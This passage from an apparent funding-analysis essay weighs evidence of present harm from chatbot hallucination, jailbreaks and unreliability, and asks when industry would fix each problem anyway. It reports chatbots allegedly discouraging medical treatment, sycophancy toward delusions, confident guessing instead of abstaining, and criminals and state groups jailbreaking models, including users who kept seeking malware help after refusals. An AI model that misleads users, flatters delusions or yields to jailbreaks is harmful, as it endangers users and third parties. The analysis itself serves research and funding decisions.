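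For a funder, the control group is the most useful part of the trial because it measures b directly. More than half of the decisions that people made with a chatbot were wrong, but people with a search engine did not clearly do better or worse. Finding that chatbot users did no better than the control group is weaker than finding that they did worse. If the groups really were equal, the chatbots added no harm in this setting, even if their advice was sometimes bad. Rebecca Payne, the GP who was the study's lead medical practitioner, warned that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous", which is surely true of some conversations but also of some web searches.

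The trial also could not measure injuries, because nobody in it was ill, and a person with real chest pain may behave differently from one reading about it on a screen. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking the right follow-up questions. That would help, because the models' medical knowledge was not the main problem. They could name the condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts. A grant to stop models inventing medical facts would therefore have done little for most of these participants. Work on reliability might have done more, since one problem was that the advice changed with the wording of the question.

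Some lawsuits involve actual patients. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) covers a suit that Scott Winters, a former pastor, filed in San Francisco on 22 July 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blockage in a lung artery). The suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of putting user engagement and profit ahead of public safety. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

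These are allegations. If they are true, they show how severe the harm from a single conversation can be, but they do not tell a funder how often it happens. Nor do they settle what Winters would have done without ChatGPT, since plenty of people put off seeing a doctor with no help from a chatbot. Lawsuits in general are a skewed sample of harm. Someone who lost a day to bad advice won't hire a lawyer, and the family of someone who died may never learn that a chatbot was involved. (Invented citations in court filings are easier to count, because judges write about them.)

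### Mental health

The largest numbers in this area come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these percentages to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

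Both numbers measure exposure, the number of people in distress who use the chatbot, so it would be wrong to put either into the formula as harm. Similarly, the number of people who arrive at a hospital with chest pain is not the number the hospital has injured. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in crisis, whatever effect it has on them.

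The counts are rough. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1,000 people in every million are planning suicide, and a detector catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everybody else. It will flag 999 people by mistake, so more than half of its alarms will be false. A detector that looks for explicit signs will also miss people who hide their intentions. The categories overlap too, because one person can show signs of both suicidal planning and psychosis.

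To estimate harm from exposure, a funder would need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, cut the rate of undesired responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It did not publish the rate before or after, so the starting rate could have been 20% or 0.2%. It did publish results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about the same subjects, in which the earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 77% of the time and the new one 91%. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. The standard is also partly a matter of judgement, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

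Even if the failure rate were known, b would still have to be estimated, which is especially hard here. Talking to ChatGPT may leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have called a crisis line, but better off if they would otherwise have talked to nobody, particularly if the chatbot suggests the crisis line. Nobody knows how many of the 1.2 million are in each position, so even the sign of H is uncertain.

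Chatbots may still cause crises. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles, and that the advice led to a crisis. As with the Florida suit, a court would have to establish what happened and what caused it.

Only some of this harm belongs in an estimate of the harm from hallucination, jailbreaks or unreliability. A chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion is usually being sycophantic, a separate fault that Ren and colleagues found to be worse in more capable models. A chatbot that responds well at first and badly after two hours of conversation has a reliability problem. OpenAI tests for this and estimates that its latest models at the time stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, on cases it had picked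 for difficulty.

### Voting information

Errors about voting are easier to study because they can be checked against an official answer. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven services ahead of the US midterm elections: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. It took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to approximate what voters ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the nonprofit's founder (Gardner, 2026), reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

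According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers on voting were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Across all the questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, Claude and Copilot together accounted for three quarters of the clear errors.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, ran a similar test for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they put 15 ordinary voter questions and five loaded ones about each of ten states to six models, in English and in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 6% were inaccurate, 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete. The researchers conclude that 12% could meaningfully mislead a voter. The true share could be higher, since their own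 definition of an incomplete answer covers cases where a voter who followed it might have a ballot rejected or miss a deadline.

Their 12% is about twice Gardner's 5.9%, but the two figures don't really conflict. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, which is where a model is most likely to be out of date. They also acknowledge that the developer interfaces they used for five of the six models may lack the election safeguards that companies build into the apps and websites voters use. And they asked each question only once, although a model can answer differently the next time.

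Both tests found larger problems in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, against 55% of the Spanish ones. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This gap would matter to a funder who gives extra weight to people who are already badly off. The results for the loaded questions were more reassuring, because no model endorsed a false claim about election fraud or similar controversies more than 4% of the time.

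So f is fairly well measured, at perhaps 5% to 12% for answers that could mislead a voter. A funder should still weight it by use, because a simple average counts the least popular service as much as the most popular. ChatGPT did better than average in Gardner's test, and in the other test the OpenAI model was the most accurate of the six, at 89%. If most voters who ask a chatbot ask ChatGPT, the unweighted average overstates the harm.

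Neither test followed any voters, so s is still a guess, and it probably varies a lot from one error to another. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. Few errors look more serious, but anyone who believed it would very likely have heard the right date before the election. A wrong deadline for returning a postal ballot is a smaller mistake, but a voter is much less likely to discover it.

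The comparison with a search engine has also become harder to make. About 60% of Americans report reading AI-generated summaries of search results, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. Someone who avoids chatbots and searches the web may still get an answer from a language model, so b now includes some AI errors.

### Crime and espionage

Jailbreaks, by contrast, often harm people who are not users. The evidence comes mainly from threat reports, in which AI companies describe the criminals and state agencies they have removed from their services.

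In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that it had stopped a criminal who was using the model to extort organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reports at least 17 targets, including some in healthcare, emergency services and government. The criminal demanded six-figure ransoms from some of them in exchange for not publishing personal data.

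Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes larger cases. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They also got into systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. People's records could be exposed in these attacks whether or not they had ever used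 Claude.

OpenAI has described fraud on a smaller scale. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. It also covers a user who targeted dissidents and critics of China around the world. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses and does not know the total. Even if 500 people had lost $5,000 each, the total would be $2.5 million, which is a serious crime but a small one by the standards of online fraud. There were also signs that some of the scammers were trafficking victims who could not leave.

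A funder can't measure the total harm just by adding up these cases. Many people whose details leak never suffer fraud as a result, so a stolen record can't be counted as a loss. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical ones, so extrapolating from them to a yearly total would exaggerate the harm. On the other hand, a company sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, and can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

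Not all misuse involves a jailbreak. The Cambodian network used ChatGPT partly to write and translate messages, and even a model that resisted every jailbreak would still translate romantic messages. Other cases are closer to jailbreaks. *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Russian-language users kept seeking help with malware after ChatGPT had blocked their direct requests. Only this second kind of harm belongs in H for a grant on jailbreaks, but published reports seldom give enough detail to separate the two.

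Measuring AI's contribution to crime also means subtracting the harm that would have happened without it, since ShinyHunters was stealing data before it had help from Claude. Anthropic tries to judge this contribution, which it calls uplift, and concludes that individuals and small groups sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. OpenAI concluded, in the update that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East covers, that most bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new abilities. Both companies can be right, because they looked at different users and Anthropic picked out its most striking cases. Neither has quantified uplift. Some of the harm would also have happened with another model, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can turn to a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

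OpenAI also reported that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This is good evidence that ChatGPT helps against fraud, but it is not a reason to lower H for jailbreak research, because better resistance to jailbreaks would stop some scammers without hindering people who ask whether a message looks suspicious. The ratio also compares numbers of uses, not amounts of money. One successful scam can lose victims more money than a thousand correct warnings save, if most of the people who asked for a warning were already too suspicious to pay.

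### The evidence side by side

The table lists the cases roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest. The ratings reflect how strong the evidence is that an AI system caused a loss, so even a careful measurement of something else gets a low rating.

| Case | Source | Quality of evidence | Numbers affected | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public using chatbots for medical decisions | Scimex | Good: randomised trial with a control group, but nobody was ill | 1,298 participants | No injuries in the trial; a wrong decision by a real patient could be fatal |
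| Espionage and data theft, 2025–26 | Anthropic | Fair: the developer's own investigation of selected cases, with uplift not quantified | Over 300,000 identity records in one case, millions of payment cards in another | Risk of fraud for individuals; loss of military and government secrets |
| Extortion, 2025 | Engadget | Fair: the developer's own investigation | At least 17 organisations | Six-figure ransom demands |
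| Voting answers, October 2026 | Gardner | Fair for errors, none for lost votes | 5.9% of sampled answers could mislead; number of voters unknown | A lost vote |
| Voting answers, June 2026 | de la Fuente and colleagues | Fair for errors, none for lost votes | 12% of English answers could mislead; number of voters unknown | A lost vote |
| Scam network in Cambodia | OpenAI | Weak: the scammers' own messages | Possibly hundreds of targets | Thousands of dollars for some victims, unverified |
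| Delayed treatment in Florida | CBS News | Weak: an allegation in a lawsuit | One person | Life-threatening |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | OpenAI | Weak: exposure only, with false positives | About 1.2 million a week | Up to death; the share due to ChatGPT is unknown |
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI | Weak: exposure only, with false positives | About 560,000 a week | Severe illness; the share due to ChatGPT is unknown |

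## Estimating when the problem would go away without the grant

A large H doesn't justify a grant if the harm will stop before the results reach anyone. A funder therefore needs to estimate t₀, the date when the same fix would have come without the grant. For some problems, the funder can look at how fast the harm has been falling and why. Invented court citations are the best example to start with, because judges write about them and a few people count the cases.

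### Invented court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings containing fake citations or other material that generative AI made up. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a fall of 19% from the first quarter to the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth.

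Charlotin credits the recent fall mostly to better AI models and tools. He also thinks the total of 2,334 is modest, "all things considered", which is fair given how many cases courts hear. But 1,390 of those are from 2026, more than from all earlier years together, so the fall starts from a high level.

On these numbers alone, the end date depends on how a funder extrapolates the trend. If the count keeps dropping by 43 a quarter, it will reach zero around the end of 2028. If it keeps dropping by 10% a quarter, courts will still be handling about 150 cases a quarter by then. A two-year grant made now would also end around then, so it would be useless under the first assumption but possibly worthwhile under the second.

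Delays also distort the counts. Judges rule on briefs weeks or months after they are filed, and some filers may have used models that were already old. Filings written today may therefore be better than the latest counts suggest. But Charlotin also needs time to find decisions through referrals, searches and automated extraction, so the counts for recent quarters may be too low. The 117 cases in the first 54 days of the fourth quarter imply about 200 for the whole quarter, barely half the third quarter's figure. This is more likely because many of the autumn's decisions have not reached the database than because the problem halved in a few weeks. A funder should ignore the fourth quarter for now and check in the spring whether the third quarter's count has grown.

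Lawyers may also have become more careful. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls that a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Appeals courts now quote that ruling to other lawyers. In June 2026 the news agency AFP reported a wider crackdown in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*. If fear of sanctions explains the fall, the models may be inventing as many cases as before, with lawyers deleting them before anyone else sees them. The harm to courts would still be lower, but it could return if lawyers became less careful.

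I doubt that this is the main explanation, because most of the people in the database were representing themselves. Just over 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, who have a career to lose and are more likely to have heard of the 2023 ruling. Sanctions haven't made every lawyer careful either. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for an American campaign group who, after being caught citing fake cases, filed a corrected brief with more of them. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes another case, in which fake authorities turned up in eight filings by outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who had used the AI tool wrongly believed that it checked citations against a legal database. Charlotin's data could help settle the matter, because if sanctions were driving the fall, cases involving lawyers should be falling faster than cases involving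 people representing themselves.

The British count is good evidence that courts there still have the problem, but it doesn't contradict Charlotin's trend. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to have ended the problem by now. But the count is a running total, so it would have kept rising even if new cases had become rarer every month. It also includes suspected and disputed cases, and some of the growth must come from judges and lawyers knowing what to look for.

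A more serious doubt is that other errors may be replacing the fake cases. A model can cite a real case for a point the case does not support, or rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned. Hicks cites recent tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on overturned decisions, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Nobody has shown that such errors are becoming more common. They may have been there all along, overlooked because the fake cases were easier to spot.

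A proposal to "reduce legal hallucinations" could address either kind of error, and the two would probably go away at different times. Software can catch an invented case by looking it up, without any improvement in the model. The Free Law Project, the American nonprofit for which Hicks writes, has offered developers a free tool for this since 2024, which checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. But to catch a real case cited for the wrong point, somebody has to read the case. So I expect work on invented citations to be useful only for a short time, and perhaps it no longer is, while work on misused ones could stay useful for years.

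### When it pays a model to say "I don't know"

Outside the courts, most of the evidence on trends comes from benchmarks. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including any it answered partly or not at all. A model that answers most questions correctly but guesses at the rest can therefore have a very high rate while giving few wrong answers.

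In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores from the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its hallucination rate works out to about 69%. Its net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly, out of the 32 it did not get right.

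The contrast between 4% and roughly 70% is real, but it makes the two models look further apart than they are. The table gives outcomes per 100 questions. Most of the figures are approximate because I calculated them from the published rates and scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
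| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48 or so | 2 | about 50 | 4% |

Argon did not rank among the top three on net score, which sets an upper limit on its accuracy. Fable gets at least 20 more questions right than Argon and about 20 more wrong, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Kalai and colleagues worked out exactly how. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p expects to gain

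p − c(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), the confidence threshold. On most benchmarks c is zero, so the threshold is zero too and even a wild guess pays. With c = 1, as in the net score on AA-Omniscience, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With c = 9 it should wait until it is 90% sure.

The value of c is low for a pub quiz and high for a court filing. If one invented case does as much harm as nine good citations do good, Argon's answers are worth about 48 − 9 × 2 = 30 points per 100 questions and Fable's are worth 68 − 9 × 22 = −130. No single threshold suits both quizzes and court filings, so Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in the instructions. A model could then learn to adjust its caution to the stakes. They want this change made to the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because adding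 another hallucination test would leave the mainstream ones still rewarding guesses.

That has started to happen. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its overall ranking of models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. Scores have also risen quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best net score was only slightly above zero. A year later the best score was 54, on a version from which the company had removed the questions that had become too easy.

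Scale does not explain all of this. In September 2026, Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied on the overall ranking, but their hallucination rates on the version of AA-Omniscience then in use were 15% and 51%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon's accuracy was also lower, at 50% against 63%. Google's next model, Carbon, was more capable than Argon, but the hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. Gemini 4 Neon came three weeks later, and 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Google's claim that it had the company's lowest rate yet in internal tests. Such varied rates among models of similar strength suggest that abstention depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

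That weakens the case for a grant to get a leading model to abstain, because at least one company already knows how. For Google's own products, t₀ has probably passed. Other companies could do the same within months, but they may not want to, because a chatbot that declines half of all hard questions can look less clever than one that answers 90% of them. A grant could add more by funding work on keeping models cautious without losing so many right answers, and by publishing methods that small developers can use.

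### Jailbreaks

Ren and colleagues found no sign that scale was making chat models harder to jailbreak, so general progress gives no obvious date by which the problem would go away. Targeted work by companies does seem to be helping. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole category of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. However, they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

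A fortyfold rise in six months seems to come from new defences. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. The two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Size, data and training compute are identical, so if Fable is harder to misuse, the safeguards must be the reason.

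Greater capability alone does not seem to be enough to make the problem go away. Claude Fable 5 was one of the strongest models when it came out in June 2026. According to *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post on arrowtsx.dev, the US government restricted it three days later because of a single jailbreak.

Hours of expert effort are a good measure of how defences are changing but a poor measure of harm. Seven hours would deter most people who want to break into a parked car, but not a state espionage group. If the first person to succeed posts the method online, everyone else needs only a few minutes to use it for as long as the company hasn't blocked it.

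Developers sometimes report that an attack no longer works at all. According to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Carbon's launch, Google said this about the model and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. An attack that never succeeds in testing might still work in practice. After 300 failed attempts, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and a real attacker will try things that were not in the test.

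The benefit of a jailbreak defence therefore ends when the company develops an equally good defence of its own or when attackers find a way round the one the grant paid for, whichever happens first. If a defence reaches users a year before the company's own but attackers get round it after four months, the benefit window is only four months. In the formula for B, r then drops towards zero long before t₀. I would guess that the window is shortest for biology and cybersecurity, where companies are working hardest, and longer for everyday crime such as fraud.

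### Agents and long tasks

An agent that books a trip or reconciles a set of accounts has to get many steps right in a row. If it gets each step right with probability q, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is

P = qⁿ.

With q = 0.99 and n = 100, P is 0.37, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right will fail almost two out of three 100-step tasks. To finish 90% of them, it can make only about one mistake in every 950 steps.

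The formula is too pessimistic about agents that check their own work. If the same agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls to one in 1,000 and P rises to 0.90. Better error correction can help as much as making a tenth as many mistakes in the first place. But the formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. An agent that has misread its instructions will get many steps wrong together and is unlikely to notice.

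In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, consistency between runs improved much more slowly than accuracy. If that continues, t₀ for reliability will come well after t₀ for most kinds of factual error. But t₀ also depends on which tasks the funder cares about. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step airline refund about 90% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the refund about 99% of the time, which would more or less solve the problem for refunds.

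For agents in general, the problem may never go away in this way, because people give better agents longer tasks. An agent that goes from 100 steps to 1,000 needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to keep the same success rate. If tasks get longer as fast as models improve, users will see about as many failed tasks as before, and each failure will waste more work. A grant for methods that work at any task length is therefore more likely to still be useful when it finishes than a grant for a fixed, short task, which larger models may solve first.

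### Who gets the newest models

All of these trends come from leading models, and most people use something else. When Google launched Carbon in October 2026, only selected users could get it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Neon followed in November. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) says it replaced Argon in the Gemini app, but *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists it there for paying subscribers. People with free accounts may have to wait for a cheaper model.

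Cost is the main reason. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the highest-ranked model costs $40 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of a word), four times the median for comparable models. An average task from the company's benchmarks takes the model 44 minutes and costs $26.54. A company is unlikely to spend that much on a free user's question about a rental deposit. A single model can also come in weaker and stronger forms. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the overall ranking at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much.

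Google is working on a distilled version of Carbon, a smaller model that learns from the larger one's outputs, and hopes to offer it to a billion users. It is uncertain whether the smaller model will be as cautious as the larger one. If it learns to copy confident answers to questions it cannot answer itself, it may learn to guess.

People who use open-weight models are further behind. In October 2026, the best model with released weights scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's ranking, 26 points below the leader. Nobody can withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded, and a company that built a customer service bot on a 2024 model may keep running it until something goes badly wrong. But less capable models don't always hallucinate more. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 28% on AA-Omniscience according to arrowtsx.dev, compared with 48% for Claude Fable 5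 and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

A grant's results often reach users after this same lag, in which case the lag doesn't give the grant more time to be useful. Suppose leading models will stop making some error in two years, and free users will get those models a year later. A research group finds a new training method in two and a half years. If the method also takes a year to reach free users, it arrives six months after the error has gone. But if the group instead builds a separate checker that works with any model, free users can have it after two and a half years and benefit from it for six months. The lag therefore favours filters, citation checkers and other tools that people can add to systems already in use.

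Frequent releases also mean that a fix tied to one model can disappear within weeks unless the developer builds it into the next one. Argon, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, was in the Gemini app for about five weeks before Neon replaced it.

### Better models and more failures

Failures can become more common even as models improve, because people use better models more. If use triples while the failure rate halves, there are 3 × ½ = 1.5 times as many failures. This makes Charlotin's numbers more encouraging than they look. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If use in court filings also grew by a fifth while cases of invented material fell by 19%, the number of cases per use fell by about a third.

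People may also check less as models get better. A lawyer who finds a fake case in every tenth answer will look up every citation, but one who has not seen a fake for six months may stop. In the formula for H, f then falls while s, the share of failures that cause a loss, rises. If f halves and s doubles, the loss per use stays the same.

But failures can rise while harm falls, because H compares the chatbot with what people would have done without it. Suppose failures cost an average of $2 per use, and people would have lost $1 per use with a search engine. With a million uses, H is $1 million. If use then triples and the failure rate halves, the total cost of failures rises from $2 million to $3 million. But people would also have lost $3 million with a search engine, so H falls to zero. A funder who sees reported failures going up should ask what the new users were doing before.

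This reasoning works for people who choose to use a chatbot instead of something else, but less well for third parties. A scammer with a jailbroken model may reach victims nobody would otherwise have contacted, so more misuse will usually mean more harm.

### Faster progress and a shorter window

General progress may now be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

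Doubling the pace does more than halve the benefit window. Suppose a problem would have gone away in D years at the old pace, and a grant's results take effect after t₁ years. If progress is m times as fast, the window is

D/m − t₁,

or zero if that is negative. The whole reduction comes out of the time left after the grant's work is done. The table shows what this does to a two-year project. In the last column AI speeds up the grant's own research as well, so that it takes one year.

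| Years until the problem ends at the old pace | Window at the old pace | Window if progress doubles | Window if the funded research also takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | none | 6 months |
| 5 | 3 years | 6 months | 1 year 6 months |
| 10 | 8 years | 3 years | 4 years |

If progress is twice as fast, the window for the five-year problem shrinks by five sixths. If the research group also works twice as fast, the window shrinks by only half. A university group may not speed up that much, because it often has less computing power and older models than a company, and it may still have to wait months for a developer to adopt its method.

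METR's estimate covers one company and tasks with a clear measure of success, so a funder should not apply it to every problem. Success is easy to measure when checking whether a case exists, but not when judging whether a brief concedes too much. AI progress could speed up or delay a fix for jailbreaks, because it helps companies build defences but also helps attackers look for holes in them. I would leave m at about 1 for jailbreaks until someone measures the effect.

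Since nobody knows D, a funder should average over several values, as with the dates in the formula for B. If 3, 5 and 10 years are equally likely, the average window is four years at the old pace and about 14 months if progress doubles. Nearly all of those 14 months come from the ten-year case, so at the faster pace the value of a two-year grant depends almost entirely on the chance that the problem is much harder to solve than it looks. An applicant should be able to explain why it would be.

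## Finding out what companies and other funders already pay for

Estimating when a problem would end anyway requires finding out who else is paying to end it. Companies that sell chatbots lose customers when the chatbots make things up, so a common reply to the argument from present harm is that the companies will pay for the fixes themselves. If so, a foundation that funds the same work does users little good, however serious the harm is.

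### The case for leaving it to the companies

Accuracy helps developers sell their models. A law firm will cancel its subscription to a research assistant that cites invented cases, and an airline will not let an AI agent handle refunds until it gets nearly all of them right. Buyers can also compare models by their published hallucination rates.

Developers also have advantages that no university group can match. They have the training data, records of what goes wrong in real conversations, and far more staff and computing power. They can release a fix to hundreds of millions of people as soon as it works. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's answers, with web search on, were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of the earlier GPT-4o. Even the explanation of hallucination by Kalai and colleagues came largely from OpenAI, where most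 of them worked.

To block jailbreaks, Anthropic uses classifiers, models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. The first version, described in early 2025, added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. According to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift in Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic says a newer version adds about 1% and rarely refuses harmless requests. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The reduction in computing may matter as much as the test result, because a company can then use the safeguard on all its models and is less tempted to keep it for the riskiest one.

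Companies seldom disclose what they spend on safety. Anthropic has partly done so in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how it divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If a company spent $10 billion a year on computing for research, 6% would be $600 million, far more than any foundation spends on AI safety.

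Anthropic also has plenty of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, puts its funds at $131 billion. A $1 million grant is less than a hundred-thousandth of that. But Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

A funder can learn little about any one problem from these figures, because a company can spend heavily on safety and nothing on the error that a particular grant would address. Anthropic's 6% covers one week at one company, and "safety work" can mean anything from studying a model's inner workings to testing whether it would help build a weapon. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the overhead of new monitoring alongside a pause in some of the company's training runs. The pause suggests that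 OpenAI was worried about models still in development rather than chatbots that get facts wrong.

### When a company's own interest is too weak

A company will normally pay for a fix if it expects to gain more than the fix costs. Let V be the value of the harm that the fix would prevent, and g the company's own gain as a share of V, through sales, reputation and lawsuits avoided. Let D be the cost of developing the fix and A the cost of putting it into the product. The company will do the whole job itself if gV is greater than D + A. It will adopt a fix that somebody else has developed if gV is greater than A. A grant for development is therefore most useful when

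A < gV < D + A,

provided that V is also greater than D + A, so that the fix is worth its full cost.

Suppose a fix would prevent $10 million of harm, and would cost $3 million to develop and $500,000 to adopt. If the company receives 50% of the benefit, it gains $5 million and will do the work without a grant. At 20%, it gains $2 million, so it won't develop the fix but will adopt one that someone else has paid to develop. At 2%, it gains only $200,000 and won't adopt the fix even then. A funder who looks only for problems that companies ignore may therefore pay for fixes that companies won't adopt.

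Competition can raise g above 100%, because a company also gains by taking customers from a rival, which doesn't itself reduce harm. This is one reason companies work so hard to reduce the errors that leaderboards measure. Several conditions lower g.

The people a model harms are not always its customers. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it, so they can't put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription. The same is true of the target of a scam that a jailbroken model helped to write. Some companies have a formal duty to such people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not the people harmed.

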